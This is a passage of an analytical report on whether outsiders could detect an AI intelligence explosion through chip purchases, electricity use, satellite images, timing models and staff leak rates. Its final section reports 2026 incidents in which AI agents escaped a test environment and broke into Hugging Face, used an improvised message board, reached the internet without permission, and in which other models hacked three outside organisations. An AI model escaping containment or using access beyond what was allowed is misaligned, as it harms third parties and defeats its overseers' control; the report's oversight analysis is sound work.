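A company can take each chip from its customers only once. After it has reallocated them all, it needs new chips and the money to pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues describe how an explosion might supply the money through an economic feedback loop. In this loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys compute and data that make the AI more capable still. The loop can operate across the whole economy or within a single company.

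Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with the terms regrouped, is

s + y × (t + d + q) > 1

Here s is the strength of the software loop alone, and revenue rises by y% when capability rises by 1%. Capability eventually rises by t% with 1% more training compute, by d% with 1% more data, and by q% with 1% more research compute. The equation assumes that the company's stocks of chips and data grow at the same rate as its revenue.

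Suppose s is 0.7, so that progress from software alone would fade. If y is 0.2 and the three variables in brackets sum to 2, the economic loop contributes 0.4. The total is then 1.1, and progress accelerates. These numbers are invented, and Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the condition from data.

The equation implies that chip purchases are an unreliable warning. If s is above 1, the company can accelerate without the economic loop for as long as its existing chips allow. It needs to buy more only when software alone is too weak. The explosion that depends most on buying chips is therefore the least sudden one, and the one that people worried about secrecy fear least. A severe compute bottleneck would make purchases a more reliable warning, because it would lower s and leave even a company with excellent software dependent on new hardware.

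Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loop to be slower than the software loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the timescale. It simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Growth in a real economy can't become infinite, but a process that takes years leaves plenty of time for visible evidence, such as invoices and building sites, to accumulate.

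AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, so they can buy chips before the revenue arrives, provided investors believe it will. A case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of compute. Local opposition may be a bigger obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, so people living nearby evidently notice these projects.

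### What outsiders can count

Only a handful of companies design most of the world's AI chips, and their accounts give a good idea of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combines earnings reports, company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. At its launch, it put cumulative capacity above 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. The method is less good at catching sudden changes, such as a burst of buying. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* explains that when a company's figures are only half-yearly or yearly, Epoch spreads them evenly across the quarters.

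Sales figures also don't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so an order for more compute appears in a cloud company's accounts, mixed with orders for everyone else. The total spending is still easy to see. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. In June, Epoch projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

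A company short of compute could rent chips instead of buying them, which may leave no trace in chip sales. SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, although both compete with its own AI developer. An AI company that took over chips already running elsewhere would expand without anyone buying chips or building a data centre. But the owner of the chips would know about the expansion.

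Electricity use is another way to estimate a company's compute. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its compute capacity over time in terms of electrical power. The figure rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years, while electrical power grew less than tenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt. Someone watching only the power supply would have missed much of the growth. TechSpot reports that Epoch also used land-use maps and permits for natural gas turbines to estimate capacity at sites such as Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, which draws about 691 megawatts.

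Satellite images provide a check on the paperwork. To cool their chips, large data centres need huge chillers, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes as hard to hide. Analysts can combine images of the chillers with permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that such images could help governments verify future agreements on AI, because permits and company announcements aren't reliable enough on their own.

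Epoch's data-centre database now covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The other 56% of the world's AI compute isn't necessarily secret, but finding a site often starts with someone talking about it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news and social media among the main ways of discovering data centres. From above, a data centre looks the same whether its chips are used to serve customers or to run AI researchers.

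Training-compute thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve, and they also don't cover most of what a company does with its chips. Running AI systems as researchers is inference, so a million of them could work for a year without crossing a training threshold, and small experiments wouldn't cross it either. Based on the estimate for OpenAI in 2024, a rule covering only final training runs would have applied to about a tenth of the relevant compute. A regulator could instead set a threshold for the total compute a company uses on research, but would need access to the company's records to enforce it.

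### One more doubling in a boom

Suppose an observer does establish that a company has twice as many chips as expected. The observer still has to work out why. If the stock of chips normally grows by a factor of g each year, an extra doubling is the same as

12 × ln 2 / ln g

months of ordinary growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's chip stock grows 3.3-fold a year, which makes an extra doubling worth seven months. Newer figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest growth of about 2.6-fold over the past year, which makes it worth nearly nine. For a company growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI was, it's six months. The company would look as though it had carried out its existing plans half a year early.

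If growth in the chip supply keeps slowing, one company's unusually large purchases will become easier to notice. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. At the 2023 rate, an extra doubling of those additions was equivalent to less than five months of growth.

For now, large jumps in chip shipments have ordinary explanations. Epoch estimates that the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped, AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch's central estimate of all the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The total doubled because Broadcom shipped more chips and switched to more powerful ones.

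Estimates for individual companies are also too imprecise to show reliably whether a company has greatly increased its compute. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. If the true figure was near the bottom of that range, DeepMind could have doubled its compute and stayed within it. The uncertainty comes largely from not knowing how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other AI work. Google could therefore give DeepMind far more compute by changing that division, again without buying more chips.

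A purchase is evidence of an explosion only if it is more likely during one than otherwise. Suppose an observer thinks there's a 5% chance that a company has begun an explosion, and the company then triples its compute budget. If the observer thought this was 90% likely in an explosion and 80% likely otherwise, their estimate should rise to about 5.6%. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is roughly triple that of 2025, and hardly anyone thinks an explosion is needed to explain the increase.

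Now suppose the company's chips triple while its customers' use stays flat, and that this would happen only 10% of the time without an explosion. With the other numbers unchanged, the estimate should rise to about 32%. Outsiders should therefore look for compute that customers and known training runs don't account for. To find it, they would need figures on customer use and internal work that companies rarely publish.

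An observer who counts chips only by their raw computing power could also underestimate how many AI researchers a company's purchases can support. Epoch estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, which raw computing power doesn't measure.

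### Orders that arrive too late

Building a data centre could take longer than a software explosion. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large projects Epoch follows take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation. If a company ran short of compute three months into a one-year explosion and started building that day, the explosion would be over before the site opened.

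The construction visible during an intelligence explosion would therefore be mostly what the company had already ordered for ordinary commercial reasons. To add compute quickly, the company would try to rent chips that are already running or fill a nearly finished building. Satellites are worst at revealing these additions because the building is already there.

Outsiders also need time to process what they see. Epoch published its estimates of each company's compute for December 2025 on September 9, 2026, more than eight months later. At the software doubling time of four and a half months that Chan and colleagues use, a company would have gone through nearly two doublings by then, even without an intelligence explosion. Regular updates should be quicker than this first edition, but companies still report their accounts quarterly. In late October, Epoch noted that Nvidia had started shipping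 its new Rubin chips but hadn't recorded any sales of them in its latest accounts, which covered the period up to July.

### What a purchase signal is good for

Chip counts are better at showing who could have an intelligence explosion than whether one has begun. The five developers in Epoch's estimates together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at most around two fifths of the world total. A government that wanted to place inspectors could start with a short list of companies. A small, unknown company would have to obtain an enormous amount of hardware before it could run a comparable research workforce.

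Chip purchases can't show when an explosion began, and a lack of new orders is poor evidence that nothing is happening. The early gains could come from chips the company already has, including those it uses to serve customers, or from deliveries that everyone expected. Once those sources run out, purchases become a stronger signal if the company keeps buying chips faster than its ordinary business would require.

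Figures on how companies divide their chips would give earlier warning than hardware purchases. OpenAI's August data show that at least one company can track allocation from week to week, and a regulator could require such reports from every large developer. The regulator could then see a sudden shift of chips from serving customers to research before anyone ordered more, although it would still have to trust or audit the numbers. Without such reports, it would have to rely on hardware purchases, which give a slower warning. That could still be adequate for an acceleration that took three years, because the company would need several rounds of new data centres to sustain it.

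## How many months would it take?

How long an explosion would take depends on how fast software is improving when AI takes over the research, and on how much each improvement speeds up the next. If there are no other bottlenecks, these two numbers are enough to estimate when progress would reach ten times its old pace. Estimates range from a few weeks to never, because nobody has measured either number well.

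Older guesses varied even more widely. According to Forethought, Bostrom thought in 2014 that AI might go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, and Yudkowsky in 2013 allowed for anything from years to seconds. Recent work at least starts from data on how AI software has improved.

### Most of the waiting comes first

Let S be software efficiency, set to 1 at the moment of full automation. The growth equation from the first section then gives the growth rate of S as

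g = g0 × S^k, where k = λ(1 − 1/r)

Here g0 is the growth rate at the start, r is the returns to research effort, and λ is the penalty for working in parallel. Doubling the speed of progress takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1, but four times as many if λ is 0.5, because researchers then duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

The pace has risen m-fold once S^k equals m. Adding up the time that software spends at each level on the way there gives

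t = (1 − 1/m) / (k × g0)

Suppose r is 1.5 and λ is 1, so k is one third. If efficiency was tripling every year, g0 is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, and reaching a tenfold pace takes 0.9 / (0.333 × 1.1) years, or about 29 months. If efficiency was growing tenfold a year, it takes about 14 months. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of both growth rates, the lower for the main training run alone and the higher for the whole process of building a model. Cutting λ to 0.5 halves k, which doubles the times to 59 and 28 months.

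The formula also shows how the pace of progress would change over time. In the 29-month case, the pace takes 16 months to double. It reaches ten times its original level 13 months later and a hundred times three months after that. An observer who waits for proof that the pace has doubled has used up half of the available time. But 16 months is a long time for even mild acceleration to go unnoticed.

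The curve, taken literally, reaches an infinite pace in the 33rd month, which is one reason not to trust its last part. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available.

### What r might be

Tadepalli collects the published estimates of r. The table adds how long the pace would take to increase tenfold under each central estimate, assuming λ is 1 and there is no other bottleneck.

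| Where the estimate comes from | r | Range | Months, if efficiency starts at 3× a year | Months, if it starts at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | never | never |
| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 150 | 72 |
| Forethought, adjusted from computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 59 | 28 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 48 | 23 |
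| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 21 | 10 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. An r barely above 1 technically produces an explosion, since the acceleration never fades, but at 1.07 progress would take between six and thirteen years to become ten times faster. A government may care less about whether r exceeds 1, which determines whether progress accelerates at all, than about whether it is 1.1 or 1.9.

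The table's rows and columns aren't independent. Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, so if efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is probably higher than estimates that assumed slower growth. Fast efficiency growth therefore shortens the wait both directly and because it implies a higher r.

Forethought's estimate of 1.2 for r depends heavily on judgement. Forethought started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, doubled it because more efficient training also makes AI smarter, and raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. It then lowered the figure to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger stocks of hardware to design new algorithms for, and to 1.2 because the easiest discoveries would already have been made. Each step is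 reasonable, but the upward steps nearly triple the original figure and the downward steps cut the result by 70%, so moderate changes to any of them could put r well below 1 or above 2.

Chan and colleagues note that if past software progress depended on growing compute, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than in the historical data. The historical estimates also measure research effort by counting people who publish papers in a field. If the count leaves out neighbouring fields that contribute ideas and grow at a different rate, the estimate of r will be wrong, and it isn't obvious in which direction.

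Chan and colleagues' own estimate is that the pace reaches ten times its starting level after about a year and a half. They average the results from three areas of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a k of 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of four and a half months, nine doublings take 17 months and bring the pace to slightly more than ten times its starting level. The formula above gives 15 months because in it the pace rises during each doubling as well as between doublings.

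The weak point is the λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. That is in tension with the paper's own warning about duplicated effort. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow λ above 1, and Forethought uses 0.6. If we keep Chan and colleagues' r of about 1.4 and their doubling time, the wait rises to 21 months with λ at 1 and to nearly three years with λ at 0.6. A year and a half is therefore towards the fast end of what their evidence supports, at least if progress starts from today's pace.

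### The jump at the start

It probably wouldn't start from today's pace. A company that replaces a few thousand researchers with millions of AI systems should see progress speed up at once, before any feedback. If automation immediately multiplies the pace by J, the time to reach m times the old pace becomes

t = (1 − J/m) / (k × J × g0)

In the 29-month example, a threefold jump cuts the wait to less than eight months, and an eightfold jump to 25 days. No plausible change in r has such a large effect.

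Forethought's median assumption is an eightfold jump in the pace of software progress, with a range from 2 to 32. Its scenario replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so labour rises 900-fold. In a simple model of research where labour and compute matter equally, this produces a 15-fold speed-up. The extra copies contribute a factor of only 2.8, because they work in parallel, while the faster thinking contributes 5.5.

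Survey estimates were similar. Five AI researchers who considered the same scenario expected overall AI progress to speed up between 2 and 20 times, with an average of 5, which Forethought converts to 10 for software alone. When the same researchers estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied 28. To be cautious, Forethought chose a median lower than either estimate. All of these figures are opinions about a situation nobody has experienced, and the factor of 5.5 depends on the assumption that a researcher who thinks 30 times faster wouldn't spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

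The jump matters even when r is below 1 and progress fades. Suppose r is 0.7 and the jump is Forethought's median. Forethought assumes that software normally doubles every three months and that λ is 0.6, which limited compute reduces to an effective 0.3. Software would then double about 15 times in the first year instead of four, which is nearly four years of normal progress. The pace would take around two and a half years to fall back to its level before the jump. With an effective λ of 1, it would fall faster, but software would still double about eight times in the first year.

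However, research will speed up suddenly only if it is automated suddenly. AI already does part of the research, so some of the speed-up comes before full automation. If full automation would make research eight times as fast as it is with unaided humans, and AI has already doubled the pace, the remaining jump is fourfold. Earlier AI systems will also have made some of the easy discoveries. A speed-up spread over several years would end at the same extreme pace, but people could measure it as it happened.

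### Three years of progress in one

Forethought put all these uncertainties into a simulation. Each run starts with full automation and a fixed stock of chips, and draws four numbers at random: the initial jump, r, the effective λ, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The program then works through one doubling of efficiency at a time. Each doubling changes how long the next one takes, as in the formula above, and lowers r a little, until r reaches zero at the limit.

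Forethought reports the results in years of ordinary AI progress, including progress from extra chips. It assumes that software contributes half of this progress, so three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. The last column below shows what would happen without any feedback, if the pace made the assumed jump and then stayed at its new level.

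| Amount of AI progress | Time it takes | Chance in Forethought's simulation | Chance from the initial jump alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

The jump alone would give almost the same one-year results, without any intelligence explosion. This is partly a coincidence, since feedback speeds up some runs while low returns and nearby limits slow down others. But the similarity means that Forethought's best-known conclusion, a roughly 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year, depends heavily on guesses about how much 900 times the labour would speed up research. Feedback matters more for the most extreme outcomes, such as ten years of progress in four months, which couldn't happen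 without it.

The limits on software are the least certain input. Forethought estimates that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation. It first assumes that training an AI system able to automate research would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, with a range from 100 to a million. It then estimates how much more efficient than a brain a learning system could be by multiplying seven guesses together. For example, a brain sees too little data for its size, and correcting that might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300.

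The product of the seven guesses ranges from about 10,000 to about 100 trillion. Forethought lowered the upper end to 10 billion because some of the gains might overlap, and it calls this input a "massive remaining uncertainty". One objection is that an error in any of the guesses carries over into the product. Another is that nobody has seen gains this large. The largest historical gain Forethought found was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

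A lower limit on how far software can improve would change the results a great deal. Three years of AI progress corresponds to a thousandfold gain, so if software could improve only a hundredfold, it could not produce that much progress. Even under Forethought's own assumptions, in two fifths of the runs the limit is too low for ten years of progress to happen at any speed.

How long the acceleration lasts also depends on how r falls as software approaches its limits. Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling, so an r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, and progress then slows. If returns stayed high until software was close to its limits, the acceleration would last much longer. It would hardly begin if returns fell sharply early on because the remaining discoveries needed enormous experiments. Forethought says its assumption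 could be badly wrong in either direction.

The simulation also leaves out some things that would shorten the wait, such as new chips, and others that would lengthen it, such as time spent understanding the AI researchers' work, testing new systems for safety and getting legal advice. It sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at exactly 1, so a shortage of experiments never puts a hard ceiling on progress. Forethought says not to trust the results beyond one significant figure. They are best read as showing that three years of progress in one year is a realistic possibility, and that thirty years of progress in one year would require much stranger conditions.

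### Training runs and slow experiments

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI researchers can use every improvement immediately. In practice, a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from many of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that the longest training runs take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't make a run finish sooner.

Today this delay is tolerable. If efficiency doubles every four and a half months, it improves by a factor of about 1.6 during a three-month training run. At ten times that pace, it would improve by a factor of about 100, and the new model would be far out of date before anyone could use it. A company that kept to three-month runs would get only four new generations of AI researchers a year. Each generation could be a large advance on the last, but the feedback between them would be slow.

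The company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. Forethought tested a version of its simulation in which the length of a run has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, so the company uses one extra doubling of efficiency for speed instead of for a better model. In the timing formula, this replaces k with k/(1 + k). The 29-month example then takes 39 months, and by the end, a run that took three months at the start takes nine days.

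That is a real delay, but not a decisive one. In the simulation, the chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 57%. It rises slightly because the company can let its training runs get longer again when progress is fading and put the savings into better models, so the change slows the decline as well as the acceleration.

Forethought's calculation assumes that everything about a training run shrinks along with the computation, but some of it might not. If staff insist on two weeks of tests before they let a new model direct research, the company can't have more than 26 generations a year, however short the runs are. A company in a race might skip the tests. But anything that takes a fixed number of days, such as a test, a failed run or a meeting to decide what to train next, takes up a growing share of the cycle as the rest gets faster.

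Other improvements need no new training run. Forethought cites an analysis of fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, which found that a single innovation often improved performance on particular tasks by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally by as much as a roughly hundredfold increase would. A company can also run an existing model with less compute by storing its numbers less precisely or sending easy questions to a smaller model. Within days, it could then run more AI researchers on the same chips. How far such improvements could go without a new model is unknown.

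Experiments cause a similar delay. If researchers spend five days of a project thinking and writing code and another five waiting for a small model to train, researchers who think 30 times faster would finish in a little over five days instead of ten, which is less than twice as fast. They could run many projects at once if they had enough chips, but that doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. AI researchers would have a strong reason to design shorter experiments, but some delay would remain.

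An acceleration can also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computation to almost nothing, the run still needs half its original computation. Efficiency doubles, perhaps very quickly, and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process. Outsiders who saw only the first few months could easily mistake a spurt for an explosion.

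### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

The timing formula starts at full automation, which hasn't happened. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether today's partly automated research is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration, using a rough calculation based on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the result is above 1. One is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year, so each 1% of extra research effort has gone with about 1% of extra efficiency, and the return is 1. Another is how much efficiency raises capability. In past data, doubling the compute used for training added about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. In the units of the calculation, which use natural logarithms,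 this gives 6.5. The remaining quantity, e, is how much each extra point on the index raises research effort. Nobody has measured it directly, so they solve for the value that would be needed:

1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e > 0.15

Each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

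To see whether this is happening, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% a point, well short of 15%. To meet the condition over the whole period, Claude would have had to make them nearly 12 times as productive.

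The true figure is probably lower than 9%. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate for a different model, Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The estimate also covers only the work that people do, while research needs compute as well. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would come to 2% to 4% per point.

But an average over 16 points would not show a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the condition would already have held over those points. The threshold is also uncertain. Their table of evidence includes an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and unchanged research inputs, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which is below the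 9% estimate. So whether the loop already sustains itself depends on the rate of efficiency growth, for which published estimates differ by a factor of three.

In a note published by METR, two of the paper's nine economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose". They list many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but they find none of the evidence overwhelming and say they can't rule out an acceleration that is both rapid and long. So the calculation is weak evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration has begun, and it provides very little evidence about what will happen next year.

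Tadepalli's model leads to a similar conclusion by a different method, since the two conditions described in the section on compute both held in only 49% of his simulations. The efficiency condition is about as likely to hold as not, because AI has been getting about 2.5 times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, while the number of researchers at leading companies has grown about 2.4 times. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress, which companies know much better than outsiders do, would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all his other inputs together.

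His more comfortable estimate, 3.45 for the growing share of tasks, relies on several inferences. The length of tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled about every 131 days. He infers from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He credits software with 46% of this progress and extra compute with the rest.

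Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of Tadepalli's rule. The company sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each one. Tadepalli couldn't use the individual ratings because Anthropic published only the totals. But AI's total share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August, so the share left to humans shrank by about a quarter in five months. Tadepalli's rule implies that it should have shrunk by nearly two thirds. Putting the slower rate into his formula lowers the return from 3.45 to just under 1.

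This makes the growing share of tasks look like a less certain part of the explosion than Tadepalli's central estimate suggests, but it doesn't show that the condition fails. His model concerns what AI could do, while the totals record what Anthropic has actually handed over, which is bound to lag. The totals also cover one company for five months, and a share that climbs so quickly from almost nothing to a quarter may still be speeding up.

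The totals also help explain how AI can take over so much research without dramatically changing its pace. Neither Anthropic's estimate of its speed-up nor METR's reaches a doubling. In Tadepalli's model, research output can reach at most about 2.2 times what the humans would produce alone when 26% of tasks are automated, and about 35 times when 75% are. One would therefore expect a modest speed-up today whether or not an explosion is coming.

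The months before full automation may give more warning than the months after it. If a company goes from automating a quarter of its research to automating three quarters, its pace will probably change long before the last human task disappears, and people who track both the automated share and the pace could see this happening. After full automation, a large initial jump might leave them only weeks before progress was ten times faster.

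## Could a company keep it secret when hundreds of its people know?

If the acceleration lasted for months, a company's staff would have time to reveal it. Researchers would see AI systems take over their work, engineers would see where the chips were going, and any of them could tell a journalist. The argument is that when hundreds of people know something this important, at least one of them will talk.

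A simple model shows how much this depends on the numbers. Suppose n people know the secret, and each leaks it at a rate of p a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak within T years is

1 − e^(−npT)

If 1,000 people know and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking the secret, the company can expect five leaks in six months, and the chance of at least one is 99%. If only 50 people know, that chance falls to 22%.

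The 1% is only an assumption. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated p from real scandals and got far lower figures. The table gives the chance of a leak within six months for the paper's lowest and highest estimates, and for 1%.

| People who know | p = 0.0004% | p = 0.0245% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 22% |
| 300 | 0.06% | 4% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 12% | 99% |

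At Grimes's lowest estimate of how often people leak, 1,000 people could keep a secret for six months with almost no risk of exposure. Having hundreds of people know therefore makes exposure likely only if AI staff leak much more often than the people Grimes studied, or if his estimate is much too low.

### A leak rate from three scandals

Grimes asked whether thousands of people could have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer. He used three conspiracies that had come to light. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, a mass surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), after about six years. In the Tuskegee experiment, US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. The FBI's forensic laboratory kept using unsound methods for six years after one of its scientists, Frederic Whitehurst, began complaining about them.

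Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA staff as insiders, which gives a leak rate of about four in a million per person per year. For the FBI, he counted 500 people, which gives a rate 60 times higher. He chose large headcounts on purpose because they lower the estimated leak rate, and he wanted to show that enormous conspiracies would fail even if people were extremely good at keeping secrets. A deliberately low estimate makes sense for a moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants, but it is little help in judging whether 1,000 people could keep quiet for six months.

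The estimated risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people are assumed to have known about PRISM. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that it may have been only hundreds, or even tens. With 300 insiders instead of 30,000, p rises a hundredfold, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 AI staff leaks within six months rises from 0.2% to about 18%. With 30 insiders, it's above 85%.

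The estimate could also be too high. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that secrets nobody has exposed can't appear in the sample. He also builds on the philosopher M Dentith's observation that the people who exposed the three scandals worked for the institutions involved but weren't conspirators. The risk of exposure therefore depends on how many people are in a position to find out, which is very hard to count. At an AI company, they might include staff who manage the data centres or the budget but aren't part of the secret project.

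The durations are more useful than the headcounts. If the risk is constant, a secret with a 50% chance of coming out over six years has about a 6% chance of coming out in any six months, and one with a 50% chance over 25 years has a 1.4% chance. An AI company that kept secrets as well as the NSA or the FBI could therefore probably hide a six-month explosion until it was over. Hagen points out that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, so later exposure doesn't mean they failed.

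But secrecy is part of the job at the NSA and the FBI, as Robbins notes, and people who break it can face serious consequences. AI researchers can resign and join a rival. They would also have a stronger reason to talk if they thought the project endangered everyone. Their leak rate could easily be many times higher than the NSA's, but nobody has measured it.

Grimes's own formula is also unsuitable for short secrets. It caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, so even for a million people who are likely to talk, it gives at most a 39% chance of exposure within six months. The simpler model above avoids this problem but, like Grimes's, treats leaks as independent, even though colleagues hear the same arguments for secrecy and sign similar contracts. Suppose p is equally likely to be 2%, because the staff are alarmed, or zero, because they all think secrecy is right. The average is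 still 1%, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 people in six months is about 50% instead of 99%.

### What came out in 2026

Evidence from the past year concerns accidents and security failures, not an explosion. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that a swarm of AI agents had broken into its systems. It didn't know whose model had powered them. OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. They had escaped from a test environment during an evaluation.

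OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but they decided the evaluation could continue. The public learned of these warnings from a technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

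OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to search its past evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found that its models had hacked into three outside organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April.

Anthropic also had trouble controlling access to Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg revealed this two weeks later.

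| What happened | When | When the public learned | Delay | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–12 | July 16 | 4–5 days | Hugging Face |
| The agents were OpenAI's | July 11–12 | July 21 | 9–10 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | June 27 | August 26 | 60 days | OpenAI |
| An OpenAI team saw agents breaking rules | Late May | August 26 | About 3 months | OpenAI |
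| Anthropic's models hacked three organisations | From April | July 30 | 3–4 months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Outsiders used the restricted Mythos model | From April 7 | April 21 | 2 weeks | A source who spoke to Bloomberg |

Nobody can calculate a leak rate from these cases, because the table can't include secrets that are still secret. This omission makes AI companies look more prone to leaks than they are and probably makes the typical delay look too short.

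Only the disclosure in the last row came from someone talking to a reporter, and that person may not have worked for Anthropic. The others came from a victim or the company responsible. An intelligence explosion might have no victim to raise the alarm, and these cases give little reason to expect that employees would.

At OpenAI, some staff knew about the agents' behaviour for around three months before the company told the public. Their silence isn't surprising, because if 50 people knew and each had a 1% chance per year of leaking, the chance of a leak in three months was only 12%. A message board in a test environment also may not have seemed worth risking a job over. People might be more willing to leak if they thought their company was about to build something far more capable than itself.

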